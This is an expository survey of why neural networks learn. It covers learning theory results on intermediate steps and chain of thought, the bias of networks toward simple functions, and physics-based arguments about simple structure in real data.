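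*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) gave the first proof that a neural network can exploit such partial results. The paper considers a wide recurrent network trained with SGD and teacher forcing, which means the network receives the correct earlier entries as input during training, even if its own predictions were wrong. At test time it has to rely on its own predictions. The final answer can be wrong only if at least one step is wrong, so its error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. With 31 steps and an error rate of 0.1% each, this limit is 3.1%.

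In the theorem, the number of training steps grows exponentially with the number of earlier values that an entry depends on, but only polynomially with the length of the list. Each entry depends on two values when the list includes the partial products, whereas without them the answer depends on all the relevant bits at once.

The same argument covers every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. Some logic circuit of polynomial size computes the function, and each gate depends on a few earlier values, so the gate outputs can serve as the partial results. Even pseudorandom functions become learnable this way, because their security assumes that the key holder keeps the intermediate values secret, and here every example includes them.

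Wies and colleagues also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model, on parities of half the input bits. It learned nothing in over two million training steps with 32 input bits and no partial results, but it learned the task easily when the data included partial results.

Their proof does not cover transformers, but *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves a similar result for a transformer with one layer. A chain of thought is a list of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. A transformer computes each new entry from a weighted average of earlier ones, a mechanism called attention. In Kim and Suzuki's simplified model, the weights depend only on position. A fixed function then maps an average of 0 to −1 and an average of ±1 to 1, which turns the average of two bits, each 1 or −1,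 into their product. Training therefore only has to find which two positions to average for each entry.

At the start of training, all earlier positions have equal weight. The gradient for an entry contains averages, over the n training examples, of the product of that entry and two earlier values. The average is exactly 1 for the right pair and about 1/√n for most others. With somewhat more than d² examples, the right positions stand out clearly enough for a single large gradient step to learn the parity.

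Kim and Suzuki also trained the model on its own earlier predictions instead of the correct values. Errors then build up along the chain, so they added a check that blocks any output based on uninformative earlier entries. With this check, the model learns one level of pairs per training step and a 32-bit parity in five steps. The loss still compares every entry with its correct value, so the data must contain the partial results with either training method.

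In the paper's experiments with 64 input bits, 32 of them relevant, a model trained only on final answers did no better than chance. A model trained on all entries, but with its own predictions as input and no check, improved on the entries but never predicted the answer. Models trained with either teacher forcing or the check solved the task.

*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent with teacher forcing also trains a one-layer transformer to compute the parity of a whole string, where there is no hidden subset to find. The paper shows that a transformer trained only on an easier task, which amounts to checking whether the first and last symbols of a string match, can also compute parity when it is applied repeatedly.

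### What a transformer can compute

Parity is easy to compute, even though it is hard to learn from examples that give only the answer. A threshold gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a certain value, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that s of the relevant bits are 1 and that s is at most 63. The first gate checks whether s is at least 32. The second subtracts 32 if it is, then checks whether the remainder is at least 16. Four more gates continue in the same way with 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the sixth gate outputs the parity.

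*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) summarises the limits on what a transformer can compute, even with the best possible weights. A transformer with fixed depth and limited numerical precision that must answer without writing out intermediate steps can compute only functions in TC⁰, the class that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute. Researchers believe, but have not proved, that TC⁰ excludes some functions that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time.

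Writing down intermediate steps removes the limit, because each new token (a symbol or short piece of text) passes through all the layers again and can build on the tokens before it. With polynomially many intermediate tokens, a transformer can compute any polynomial-time function, but Abbe and colleagues show that with only logarithmically many it is still confined to TC⁰. A transformer whose depth grows polynomially with the input can also compute any polynomial-time function, without intermediate tokens. None of these results shows that training finds the right weights.

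### Learning a program from its traces

If the data contain every step, even a very simple model can learn functions that it could not compute in a single step. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proved this for linear predictors, which choose each token by comparing weighted sums of the earlier ones. When the only tokens are 0 and 1, such a predictor is a threshold gate. A single gate cannot compute whether exactly one of two bits a and b is 1, but the predictor can do it by writing two tokens. It first writes t = 1 if a + b ≥ 2 and t = 0 otherwise, and then writes 1 if a + b − 2t ≥ 1 and 0 otherwise. It can compute any threshold circuit in the same way, with one token per gate. If the training data show all the tokens, learning each gate is a separate linear classification problem, which is easy.

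Malach calls the number of tokens that a task requires its length complexity. For parities of n bits, this is about log n, as in the circuit with six gates, while the method of Wies and colleagues uses on the order of n tokens. Shortening the chain can make each step harder to learn. If a step can be the parity of k bits, about n/k steps are enough, but the resources needed to learn one step with gradient descent grow exponentially with k. Malach also points out that the difficulty remains, because data with all the intermediate tokens may be hard or impossible to obtain.

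In one of his experiments, a network with 775 million weights and no attention trained on four-digit multiplications with every step written out. It got 96.9% of new products exactly right, the same as a transformer about nine times its size. A transformer with 70 million weights, trained on the same kind of data, got 72% of the digits right, so the choice of network still matters when the data include detailed steps.

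Malach's linear predictor has separate weights for each position in the chain, so the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the chain's length. Language models use the same weights for every token. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many examples are needed when every step uses the same rule. Suppose the rule for the next token comes from a class of VC dimension D and the answer is the T-th token. Learning from answers alone can take about D·T examples. If the data show the whole chain, about D·log T are enough, because every example contains T applications of the rule. For D = 100 and T = 1,000, that is roughly 700 examples instead of 100,000, ignoring constants.

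The saving in computation is larger. When the rule is a threshold gate applied to the last d tokens, linear programming can find a gate that fits all the chains in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the resulting functions from final answers alone.

Joshi and colleagues then constructed a class of next-token rules that covers all programs. They represent a program as a Turing machine, which moves along a tape, reads and writes one symbol at a time, and follows a table of instructions. A machine with S states has 3S instructions, one for each combination of a state and a symbol (0, 1 or blank). Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction in which it moves. Every step in the training data therefore reveals one instruction, which the learner can copy into a table. The learner also has to work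 out which symbol the machine is reading by looking up what the machine last wrote at that position, however long ago, and attention is well suited to this kind of lookup.

The number of examples needed depends on the length of the program and at most weakly on its running time. Kosoy gives short programs with a polynomial time limit as an example of a class too large to learn efficiently, but full traces in the data remove the need to search through that class. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) and *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) address the remaining statistical question of how the number of examples must grow with the length of the chain.

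### Tasks that need many inputs at once

Abbe and colleagues propose using a task's globality degree to tell whether it needs intermediate steps. The globality degree is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with how often each token occurs in the input, give noticeable information about the answer. In their main example, the input lists the connections between 2n points, which form either one large loop or two loops of n points each. The task is to decide whether two given points are connected. Any n − 1 connections look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n.

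The number of training steps that transformers needed on this task rose steeply with n. A transformer with 10 million weights failed for n = 7 and above, even after 100,000 steps with 512 fresh examples per step. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer starting from random weights can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays bounded as the input grows. They proved that training fails on a variant of the loop task when gradients are averaged over the whole distribution.

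The negative result still holds when the transformer can write intermediate tokens but the loss depends only on the final answer. Intermediate tokens help when the training data contain the steps to write, such as a walk around the loop from one of the two points. Each step then only requires finding the connection from the current point to the next. The negative result is about training from random weights, so a language model that has already learned from text how to write out steps might still improve by training on answers alone.

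The form of the steps also affects how well the model handles problems longer than those it was trained on. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers to compute each step from only the question and the previous step. In one format, models trained to add numbers of up to 10 digits could add numbers of up to 18, and models trained on parities of up to 30 bits could compute parities of 50 to 55 bits.

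Intermediate results can also come as separate, easier questions. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studies a task in which the input contains k permutations (reorderings of N objects) and a starting object. The answer is the object reached by applying these permutations to the starting object, in alternation with k hidden permutations that are the same in every example. When k = 1, each question reveals one entry of a hidden permutation. A learner that knows this permutation can use questions with k = 2 to work out the next one, and so on. If the data contain only long compositions, the learner has no easier questions to start from.

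### Daniely's hierarchy of labels

In Daniely's theorem, the intermediate results are yes/no labels, such as "contains a wheel" or "contains a car", and the training data include all n labels for each example. The labels form levels. Those on the lowest level are simple functions of the input, and the others are simple functions of labels on lower levels. A function is simple here if its value is the sign of a polynomial of degree at most K, for a fixed K, whose coefficients are not too large and whose value is never too close to zero. Any function of K yes/no values is simple in this sense. The learning algorithm is not given the level of each label.

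The partial products of a parity form such a hierarchy. With 32 relevant bits, it has 31 labels on five levels, and K is 2.

The learner is a residual network with many blocks. Each block applies fixed random hidden units to its input and adds weighted sums of their outputs to that input. SGD trains the weights in these sums, one block at a time, to predict all n labels. Training each block is a convex problem.

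The first block learns to produce outputs with the same signs as the labels on the lowest level, but the sizes of these outputs still vary. A simple function of exact values of ±1 may not be a simple function of these outputs, so further blocks have to bring them closer to ±1. The proof uses the polynomial 1.5z − 0.5z³, which a block can approximate and which moves values between −1 and 1 away from zero and towards ±1. Applying it eight times to 0.1 gives 0.998. Once the outputs are close enough to ±1, the next block can learn the labels on the second level, and the process repeats for every remaining level.

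The network size, the number of examples and the training time are polynomial, but the bounds are large. The bound on the number of examples contains the factor n^(2K+1), which is 10^15 for n = 1,000 labels and K = 2. Daniely expects that much better bounds are possible.

The main advance is the depth of the targets, whose number of levels can grow polynomially. If every gate in a logic circuit of polynomial size is made a label, the network learns them all. According to Daniely, earlier theorems of this kind covered only targets that networks of logarithmic depth can compute. An efficient learner could not go beyond polynomial depth, because it would not have time to evaluate the function it had learned. Wies and colleagues had already covered all polynomial-time functions, but their network receives the intermediate results in the order of the computation and writes them out one by one.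 Daniely's network receives only the input at test time and never needs the order of the computation.

### Whether teachers supply the steps

Daniely argues that such hierarchies are available in practice because people label the data. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers tried to write down the procedure people use to recognise a car, and failed because nobody has full access to it. But a person who recognises a car can also point out wheels, windows and dark areas, and each label reveals a little of the procedure. Daniely sees the internet as a huge collection of such labels, from very simple to very complex, and suggests that this is a large part of why language models succeed.

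He supports the argument with a theorem about a simplified brain that has r layers of d neurons. Each neuron is on or off depending on K neurons in the layer below, and the target depends on K neurons in the top layer. Learning the target from answers alone may be infeasible, since the brain could be computing a cryptographic function, so the teacher also gives q labels for each layer. Each label is the majority vote of k randomly chosen neurons, with some votes reversed at random. If q is large enough, the labels almost certainly form a hierarchy that the network can learn.

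This is because, for a fixed input and k = 11, a neuron's vote agrees with the result about 62% of the time. Adding up the results of all the votes it took part in, with the reversals undone, therefore shows whether the neuron is on. So the labels for one layer determine its neurons, which determine the neurons and labels of the next layer.

The theorem requires q, the number of labels per layer for each example, to exceed k²·d·ln N, up to constants and logarithmic factors, where N is the number of possible inputs. For k = 11, d = 1,000 and all possible 1,000-bit inputs, that is about 84 million labels for a layer of only 1,000 neurons.

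The votes also cover every layer equally well, whereas people can name wheels and windows but have little access to the early stages of their own vision. Missing levels can make the hierarchy useless. If the teacher in the parity example gave only the two products of 16 bits and the final answer, even the simplest labels would be parities of 16 bits, which gradient descent could not learn.

Real datasets contain far fewer labels. Daniely notes that an image usually comes with only one of the labels that apply to it, such as "dog" without "animal". He says hierarchies are still efficiently learnable from such data, but whether gradient descent on networks can learn them is an open problem. None of CIFAR-10's ten labels is a step towards another, yet Zhang and colleagues' convolutional networks classified most of the test images correctly, so they must have found useful intermediate features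 without labels for them. The Random Hierarchy Model shows one way this can happen, since its low-level features correlate with the final label. Daniely leaves to future work a related case in which simpler versions of a target make the full version easier to learn.

Text comes closer to what the theorems assume, because proofs, recipes and worked sums spell out many steps. But writers leave out steps they expect readers to fill in, and the theorems give little indication of how many steps in a row can be missing before training fails. Even for parity, Wies and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number of partial results would help as much as a number that grows with the input.

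Daniely hypothesizes that real data become hierarchical once they have enough labels, and he acknowledges that this is untested. His theorem also assumes layerwise training, an unusual loss function and hidden layers with exactly as many dimensions as there are labels, and it does not cover attention. He concludes that supervised learning is inherently tractable "given the right supervision". This conclusion depends mostly on that condition, because even a cryptographic function is learnable with sufficiently detailed supervision.

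The teacher argument is also limited to functions that people can compute. Networks learn to predict things that nobody can work out unaided, such as next week's weather or the folded shape of a protein. Weather records include the intermediate states that the atmosphere passes through during the week, but a database that pairs protein sequences with their final shapes has no record of the folding. A teacher's hints therefore can't explain why networks can learn to predict those shapes from such a database.

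## The preference for simple functions

When the data contain only inputs and answers, a vast number of functions fit them equally well. One account of how training picks a good one is that every function has a weight, and training tends to return functions with large weights. There is no small set of reachable functions on this account, because a network that can memorise random labels can reach almost any labelling of its training inputs. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020), Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov distinguish a model's support, meaning the datasets it can produce at all, from its inductive biases, meaning how much probability it gives to each. They want a model to have wide support but give most of its probability to the kind of problem at hand.

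A weighting can do the work of a small hypothesis class. The number of examples that is enough for a finite class H, m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε, comes from splitting the failure probability δ equally among the functions in H. One can also split it unequally and give each function f the share P(f)·δ, where the P(f) add up to at most 1 and do not depend on the data. The same argument then gives

m = (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

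for whichever function f the learner returns. With ε = δ = 0.01, a function with P(f) = 2^(−100) needs about 7,400 examples, and one with P(f) = 2^(−10,000) needs more than ninety times as many. The formula excludes no function with a positive weight, but an improbable function has to fit more data before the fit means anything.

### What random weights compute

For a neural network, the natural choice of P(f) is the probability that the network computes f when its weights are random. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied this prior over functions in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). They expected it to obey

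P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b are constants that do not depend on f. Ideally, K(f) would be the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs all its values. No algorithm can compute that length, so in practice K(f) is a computable stand-in.

The bound comes from an argument about codes. Suppose the rule for turning weights into functions has a short description. Anyone who knows the rule can compute every P(f) and assign each function f a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so more probable functions get shorter codewords. The rule and the codeword together form a program for f, so K(f) is at most log₂(1/P(f)) plus a constant. Rearranging gives the bound with a = 1.

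The bound implies that a function that random weights often compute must be simple. But a simple function can still be rare, and the bound would also hold if there were no preference for simple functions. If all 2^128 yes/no functions of seven bits were equally likely, each would have probability 2^(−128), which satisfies the bound because none needs a program much longer than 128 bits. Valle-Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the theory gives the form of the bias but does not prove that it exists, so experiments are needed to show that it does.

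### Seven input bits

Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied networks with seven input bits and a yes/no output in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). There are 128 possible inputs, so a function is a string of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, such strings. They randomly drew the weights of a ten-layer network with 40 units per hidden layer 10^8 times and recorded the function each draw produced. They measured K using Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low when a string keeps repeating earlier patterns.

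With tanh units and moderate weights, P(f) fell roughly as 2^(−K). The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. If the preference were slightly weaker, with P(f) falling as 2^(−0.9K), functions with K near 100 would together be about 1,000 (2^10) times as likely as those with K near zero.

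Mingard and colleagues then trained the network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit each training set, and a learner that picked among them uniformly at random scored at chance. The network did far better than chance on simple targets. Over 1,000 random starts, the function it found most often was typically somewhat simpler than the target. The network did poorly on very complex targets.

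### Weakening the preference

These results alone do not show that the preference causes the generalisation, since some other property of the network might be responsible. To test this, Mingard and colleagues varied the preference by changing the standard deviation σ_w of the initial weights. In a deep tanh network with large weights, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so similar inputs can produce unrelated outputs. Physicists call this the chaotic regime. (The prior of a ReLU network hardly changes with σ_w.)

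At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, by the paper's estimate. Even this preference is too weak to offset the growth in the number of complex functions. After training, this network usually found functions more complex than the target, and its test error on simple targets was much higher than at σ_w = 1. On very complex targets, the two networks did about equally badly.

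In another experiment, with 100 training inputs, the researchers discarded every solution above a complexity limit. For a learner that chose uniformly among the remaining functions, test error grew in proportion to the limit once the limit exceeded the target's complexity. For the network with σ_w = 1, raising the limit made little difference. This is direct evidence that a preference for simple functions can replace a hard limit on complexity.

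Mingard and colleagues also checked whether the prior of untrained networks predicts which functions SGD finds. Suppose we repeatedly draw random weights and discard every network that makes an error on the training set S. The remaining functions keep their relative probabilities, so each function f appears with probability P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit S. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. For m = 64, that is about 4% when ε = 0.05 and less than one in a million when ε = 0.2. Mingard and colleagues multiplied this probability by the prior and grouped the functions by complexity. This approximate calculation used no information about SGD, but it gave a distribution close to that of the functions SGD found, for both values of σ_w and for several targets and training set sizes.

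The researchers also trained fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs until the networks fitted every label. Test error rose with σ_w and with depth, both of which push a network towards chaos. When they corrupted a quarter or half of the MNIST labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of a smaller σ_w shrank, as it had in the experiments on bits.

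### Short formulas and small weights

Lempel–Ziv complexity has no special connection with neural networks. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, an Oxford doctoral thesis (Mingard, 2025), constructs a two-layer network whose weights measure complexity directly. Its hidden weights are each −1, 0 or 1, and the biases make each hidden unit compute an AND of some input bits or their negations. The output is an OR of these ANDs, or the negation of that OR. For example, "exactly one of a and b is 1" is (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a), which takes two hidden units and four non-zero hidden weights. The smallest number of non-zero hidden weights that can compute a function is therefore the length of its shortest formula of this kind.

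With four input bits, 10^8 random draws produced all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions, and functions with short formulas generally came up far more often. Weight decay strengthens this preference by multiplying the probability of a function with formula length K by about e^(−λK), where λ is the size of the penalty. This is a discrete counterpart of the variation norm, which also turns a limit on weights into a measure of how complicated a function is.

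Parity requires a long formula, with k·2^(k−1) terms for k bits, or 32 for four bits and 448 for seven. In experiments with seven input bits, weight decay improved accuracy on parities of up to four bits. For the four-bit parity, the network found exactly the shortest formula, which has eight ANDs of four terms each. It never learned the seven-bit parity, and more training data lowered its test accuracy, presumably because flipping any one bit changes the label, so the most similar training examples all have the opposite label. Ordinary SGD cannot train a network with discrete weights, so these results come from random search and Bayesian sampling.

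### Zipf's law

The thesis also studies the shape of the prior in ordinary networks, in a chapter that had not appeared as a paper when Mingard submitted the thesis in October 2025. If there are about 2^K functions of complexity K, each with probability about 2^(−K), then the R-th most probable function has probability about 1/R. This is Zipf's law, which also roughly describes word frequencies.

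Mingard measured the prior on small sets of real inputs with two possible labels. Twenty inputs have about a million possible labellings, and 10^8 draws from the prior produced every one. The probability of the Rth most common labelling was proportional to 1/R, except among the few most common labellings and the rarest ones. This held for fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, transformers and a kernel method. With 100 inputs, most of the roughly 10^30 possible labellings never appeared, but those that did had the probabilities that a 1/R law over all the labellings would give.

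He argues that a learner needs such a prior. If a Bayesian learner's prior falls as 1/R^α with α below 1, and it sees only a fixed fraction of the inputs, its error on unseen inputs cannot go to zero as the number of inputs grows. This holds even if the functions closest to the target come first in the ranking. In that best case, his formula for a learner that has seen half of all inputs gives an error of at least 29% for α = 0.5, but only about 0.2% for α = 0.9. This theorem alone therefore does not rule out a prior slightly flatter than Zipf's law in practice. When α is above 1, a learner that allows for some wrong labels underfits exponentially many targets.

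A Zipf-shaped prior is not sufficient for prediction, though. Mingard describes one that follows the law but is useless because it ignores everything about the inputs. Prediction depends on which functions are most probable under the prior, and that order differs between architectures. His theorems concern the amount of data and put no limit on computing time.

### Why simple functions take up more room

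Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory relates the preference to the geometry of the weights. A simple example is a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = a·tanh(bx). It computes the zero function whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the solutions form two crossing lines. The weights that keep the output within δ of zero are roughly those with |ab| below δ, which cover an area of order δ ln(1/δ). To compute tanh(x), both weights must be 1 (or both −1). The output stays within δ of tanh(x) only if each weight is within about δ of these values, which leaves an area of order δ². With δ = 0.01, the two areas are about 0.05 and 0.0001, so random weights are hundreds of times as likely to give a function near zero as one near tanh(x).

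In general, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε^λ, up to logarithmic factors, where λ is the learning coefficient. If the data determine all p weights, λ is p/2. At a degenerate solution, where some changes to the weights barely alter the function, λ is smaller. A function that leaves many hidden units unused allows many such changes. In the example, the loss is about δ², so λ is 1/2 for the zero function and 1 for tanh(x).

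After n examples, a Bayesian learner gives a region of weights with average loss L a probability proportional to about e^(−nL)·n^(−λ), where λ is lower for simpler solutions. With n = 10,000 and equal loss, lowering λ by 10 multiplies the probability by 10^40. The more complex solution is more probable only if its average loss is lower by more than about 0.0092. This threshold falls as n grows, so a smaller reduction in loss is enough for the learner to favor the more complex solution.

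Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, reach a related conclusion for a learner that averages the predictions of all networks, weighted by how well each has predicted so far. Let w be the prior probability of all weight settings whose predictions are within ε² of the true distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence per example. Over n predictions, the learner's average excess loss is at most

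ε² + (1/n) log₂(1/w).

The proof drops every network outside this neighbourhood from the average. This can only lower the probability the learner assigns to the data, so the excess loss calculated from the remaining networks is an upper bound on the true excess loss. The remaining networks have an excess loss of ε² per example, and their share w of the average adds log₂(1/w) bits to the total loss over all examples. If w is 2^(−100), this adds 100 bits in total, or 0.01 bits per example over 10,000 examples.

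The size of the hypothesis class does not appear in the bound. Feder and colleagues call a target simple if w is large, and they point out that whether a target is simple depends on the architecture. In a linear model, w is about the same for every target, but it varies enormously in a deep network because many weight settings compute the same function. Their analysis assumes that some setting of the weights gives the true distribution exactly.

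### Low complexity in real data

A preference for simple functions helps only if real targets are simple. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024) that they are, and that datasets from unrelated fields share this simplicity.

The researchers used trained classifiers to compress labels. If a classifier gives the correct label probability p, that label can be stored in about log₂(1/p) bits. The total length of these codes plus the size of the compressed classifier is an upper limit on the complexity of the labels, given the inputs. Written out directly, the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 take about 166,000 bits. If the labels were random, the chance that any program could save even 100 bits would be about 10^(−30). Convolutional networks compressed the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 far below their direct size, and fully connected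 networks did the same for most of the tabular datasets they tried.

Goldblum and colleagues also trained convolutional networks, which are designed for images, on tabular data, treating each column as a pixel. The tasks included predicting clicks on advertisements and flight delays, where neighbouring pixels have no special relationship. The networks could still be compressed enough for the resulting bounds on test error to account for most of their accuracy. In a third set of experiments, the language model GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to number sequences that short formulas generate. Larger versions showed this preference more strongly, and language models with random weights also had it.

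The compression results are weaker evidence than they seem. Any classifier that beats guessing will compress the labels of a large enough dataset, so the results show little more than that networks learn these tasks. The experiment with tables is more informative because no one designed the image network with flight delays in mind. But people collect and publish tables when they expect the columns to predict something, so the sample favours learnable tasks.

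### A soft bias over a large class

Wilson, who also worked on the compression study, makes a general case in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) for favouring simple functions rather than excluding complex ones. One example uses polynomials. Instead of choosing a low degree, one takes a high degree and adds a penalty Σ γ^j w_j², where w_j is the coefficient of x^j and γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty on x and 32,768 on x^15. The fit therefore uses high powers only when they are needed to match the data. On three test problems, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as an unpenalised one of degree 2 or 15 for every size of training set. A penalised polynomial of degree 150 could fit pure noise and still give a reasonable curve on structured data.

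So Wilson thinks no new theory is needed to explain a model that memorises noise and also generalises. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the experiment with random labels, had asked for a formal measure that makes large networks count as simple and distinguishes real labels from random ones. Wilson answers that compressed size is such a measure. The number of bits in a trained network's compressed weights replaces log₂(1/P(f)) in a bound like the one above. He cites a bound of this type which guarantees, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

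He extends the argument to architecture. Networks with a soft preference for rotational symmetry predicted molecular properties about as well as networks with the symmetry built in, and did much better on data where the symmetry was only approximate.

However, such guarantees come after training and certify only that a particular network is simple. They don't explain why training found a compressible solution or which new targets would lead to one.

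### Simplicity depends on the language

Changing the programming language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most the length of a translator between the two languages. This hardly matters for a large dataset, but a translator can easily be longer than 128 bits, the length of the entire output table in the experiments with seven input bits. At that size, the choice of language could reverse any ranking. For example, a short program can generate the table for the parity of seven bits by starting with 0 and repeatedly appending an inverted copy of the table so far, but parity's shortest formula in Mingard's sense is at least as long as that of any other function of seven bits.

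Mingard and colleagues reply that other complexity measures give similar results. Feder and colleagues remove the ambiguity over which measure to use by letting the architecture define simplicity, but this makes it true by definition that networks favour simple functions. The substantive claim is then that real targets have large weight. Testing that claim on a new task would require a description of those targets that does not refer to the network.

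### From 128 inputs to photographs

A sample of 10^8 draws contains hardly any functions with probabilities below 10^(−8), so the behaviour of the prior over the remaining thirty orders of magnitude must be extrapolated. Counting every weight setting is possible only for much smaller models. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* does this for a single threshold unit with seven inputs and three bits per weight, which has 2^24, or about 17 million, settings. For functions of photographs, even a single function's output table is too long to write down.

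Mingard and colleagues can answer that only the training and test images matter, not the full table, and that they found the same pattern in their image experiments. They also note that the Bayesian prediction can be calculated exactly for infinitely wide networks, and that it agreed closely with their small trained network on seven bits. This makes it likely that networks have the same kind of preference when they learn from photographs. But for images they could measure complexity only by estimating the density of a network's decision boundaries around 1,000 MNIST digits, and they used only fully connected networks.

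### Simple functions that nobody can find

P(f) does not measure how long it takes to find f. A pseudorandom function has a short description, consisting of its code and key. A network with polynomially many weights of limited precision can compute it, so the neighbourhood of the solution has a weight w for which log₂(1/w) is polynomial. By the bound of Feder and colleagues, their averaging learner would then predict the function from polynomially many examples. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can do that, so the averaging cannot be carried out efficiently on every target. Feder and colleagues suggest approximating it with Langevin dynamics, which is SGD with added noise. It samples from the right distribution if it runs for long enough, but on pseudorandom targets this would take longer than any polynomial time.

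Low description length cannot be the whole reason real tasks are learnable, because training must also be able to find the short description. Defenders of the simplicity account can fairly reply that it addresses a narrower question, which is why SGD arrives at one fitting function rather than another on datasets where it easily reaches zero training error. But that reply takes for granted that the data are easy to fit.

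### The part the optimiser plays

Wilson argues that generalisation does not require the biases of SGD. He cites Geiping and colleagues, who trained large residual networks almost as well with full-batch gradient descent as with SGD, and Chiang and colleagues, who drew random weights until they fit the data and found competitive test accuracy. Drawing random weights is impractical for problems much beyond small ones. Mingard and colleagues use a bound under which the chance that random weights fit m examples is at most about e^(−mε), where ε is the resulting test error. For 50,000 images and an error of 5%, the expected number of draws is at least 10^1,085.

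In two-layer networks, however, training can reduce the number of examples needed in a way that the prior does not explain. As a fully connected network becomes infinitely wide, Bayesian learning with its prior becomes a kernel method whose kernel depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them. To learn the cube of the input's component along one hidden direction, such a method needs about d³ examples, while SGD needs about d. Mingard also finds that strong weight decay and large learning rates lead to functions that one would not predict from P(f) alone.

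Mingard and colleagues respond that the prior explains why large networks generalise at all, while the optimiser may matter a great deal for making them generalise better. They expect that SGD enables feature learning and that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases the optimiser adds. This distinction works for MNIST, where kernels already do well. But when a kernel would need an infeasible number of examples to learn a target, whether the network generalises at all depends on how it is trained.

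## Symmetry, locality and low dimension in real data

A preference for simple functions explains successful learning only if real targets are simple in a sense we can check without a network. Physics is a natural place to look for this simplicity, because photographs, sounds and weather records all come from physical processes, and the known laws of physics are short.

### Short laws

In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017) ask how networks with only a few million weights can classify photographs well. Specifying an arbitrary function that gives the probability that a million-pixel greyscale image shows a cat would take 256^1,000,000 numbers, one for each possible image.

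To explain this, they start with p(x|y), the probability of image x given label y, and define the energy H_y(x) = −ln p(x|y). By Bayes' theorem, the probability of label y given image x is proportional to p(y)·e^(−H_y(x)). A network that can compute the energy for every label therefore needs only one more standard layer, which exponentiates its inputs and rescales them to add up to 1.

Energy functions in physics are usually polynomials of degree 2 to 4, so with n variables they have at most about n⁴ coefficients. Locality and symmetry reduce this number much further. For example, if a microphone records the air pressure at 1,000 successive moments, a general energy function of degree 2 has 501,501 coefficients. If only neighbouring moments interact (locality), about 2,000 remain. If the law is also the same at every moment (symmetry), 3 remain.

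In *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, Roberts (2021) makes a similar count for the laws themselves. The table applies this count to 100 particles on a 10 by 10 grid.

| Which particles can interact | Interaction strengths to measure |
|---|---|
| Any group of any size | about 10^30 |
| Any group of up to four | about 4 million |
| Neighbours on the grid | about 200 |
| Neighbours, with the same strength everywhere | 1 |

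Measuring 10^30 unknown strengths would take about as many experiments as one could ever perform on the system, so the law would predict nothing new. A learner whose target is an arbitrary function faces the same problem. Roberts speculates that sparse interactions may even be necessary for the existence of observers who can do local experiments, but he acknowledges that it is unclear how to apply the argument to machine learning.

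A simple law governing particles does not give a simple rule for the pixels in an image. Lin and colleagues note that discarding some of the variables in a simple system, or observing only complicated functions of them, generally leaves a complicated distribution. A camera does both, because it records only the light that reaches the lens and merges everything along each line of sight into one pixel.

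They also argue that nature generates data in stages, each depending only on the one before. In their example, a few cosmological parameters determine the density fluctuations of the early universe. These determine the microwave background radiation, which a satellite records mixed with radio noise from our galaxy. They prove that the best possible inference can undo such stages one at a time, in reverse order. A deep network could therefore use a few layers to undo each stage.

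This proof shows that a function for undoing each stage exists, but not that it is easy to compute. If a stage is a one-way function, no efficient algorithm can undo it. Lin and colleagues say only that networks can plausibly carry out each step efficiently.

### Multiplying twenty numbers

If a computation does consist of stages, doing them all at once can be very expensive. Lin and colleagues show this with multiplication. Let σ be a smooth activation function with σ″(0) ≠ 0. Four hidden units are enough to multiply two small numbers:

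uv ≈ [σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(−u + v)] / 4σ″(0).

The constant and linear terms of σ cancel, and the quadratic terms leave (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv. Shrinking the inputs and scaling up the output to compensate makes the error arbitrarily small.

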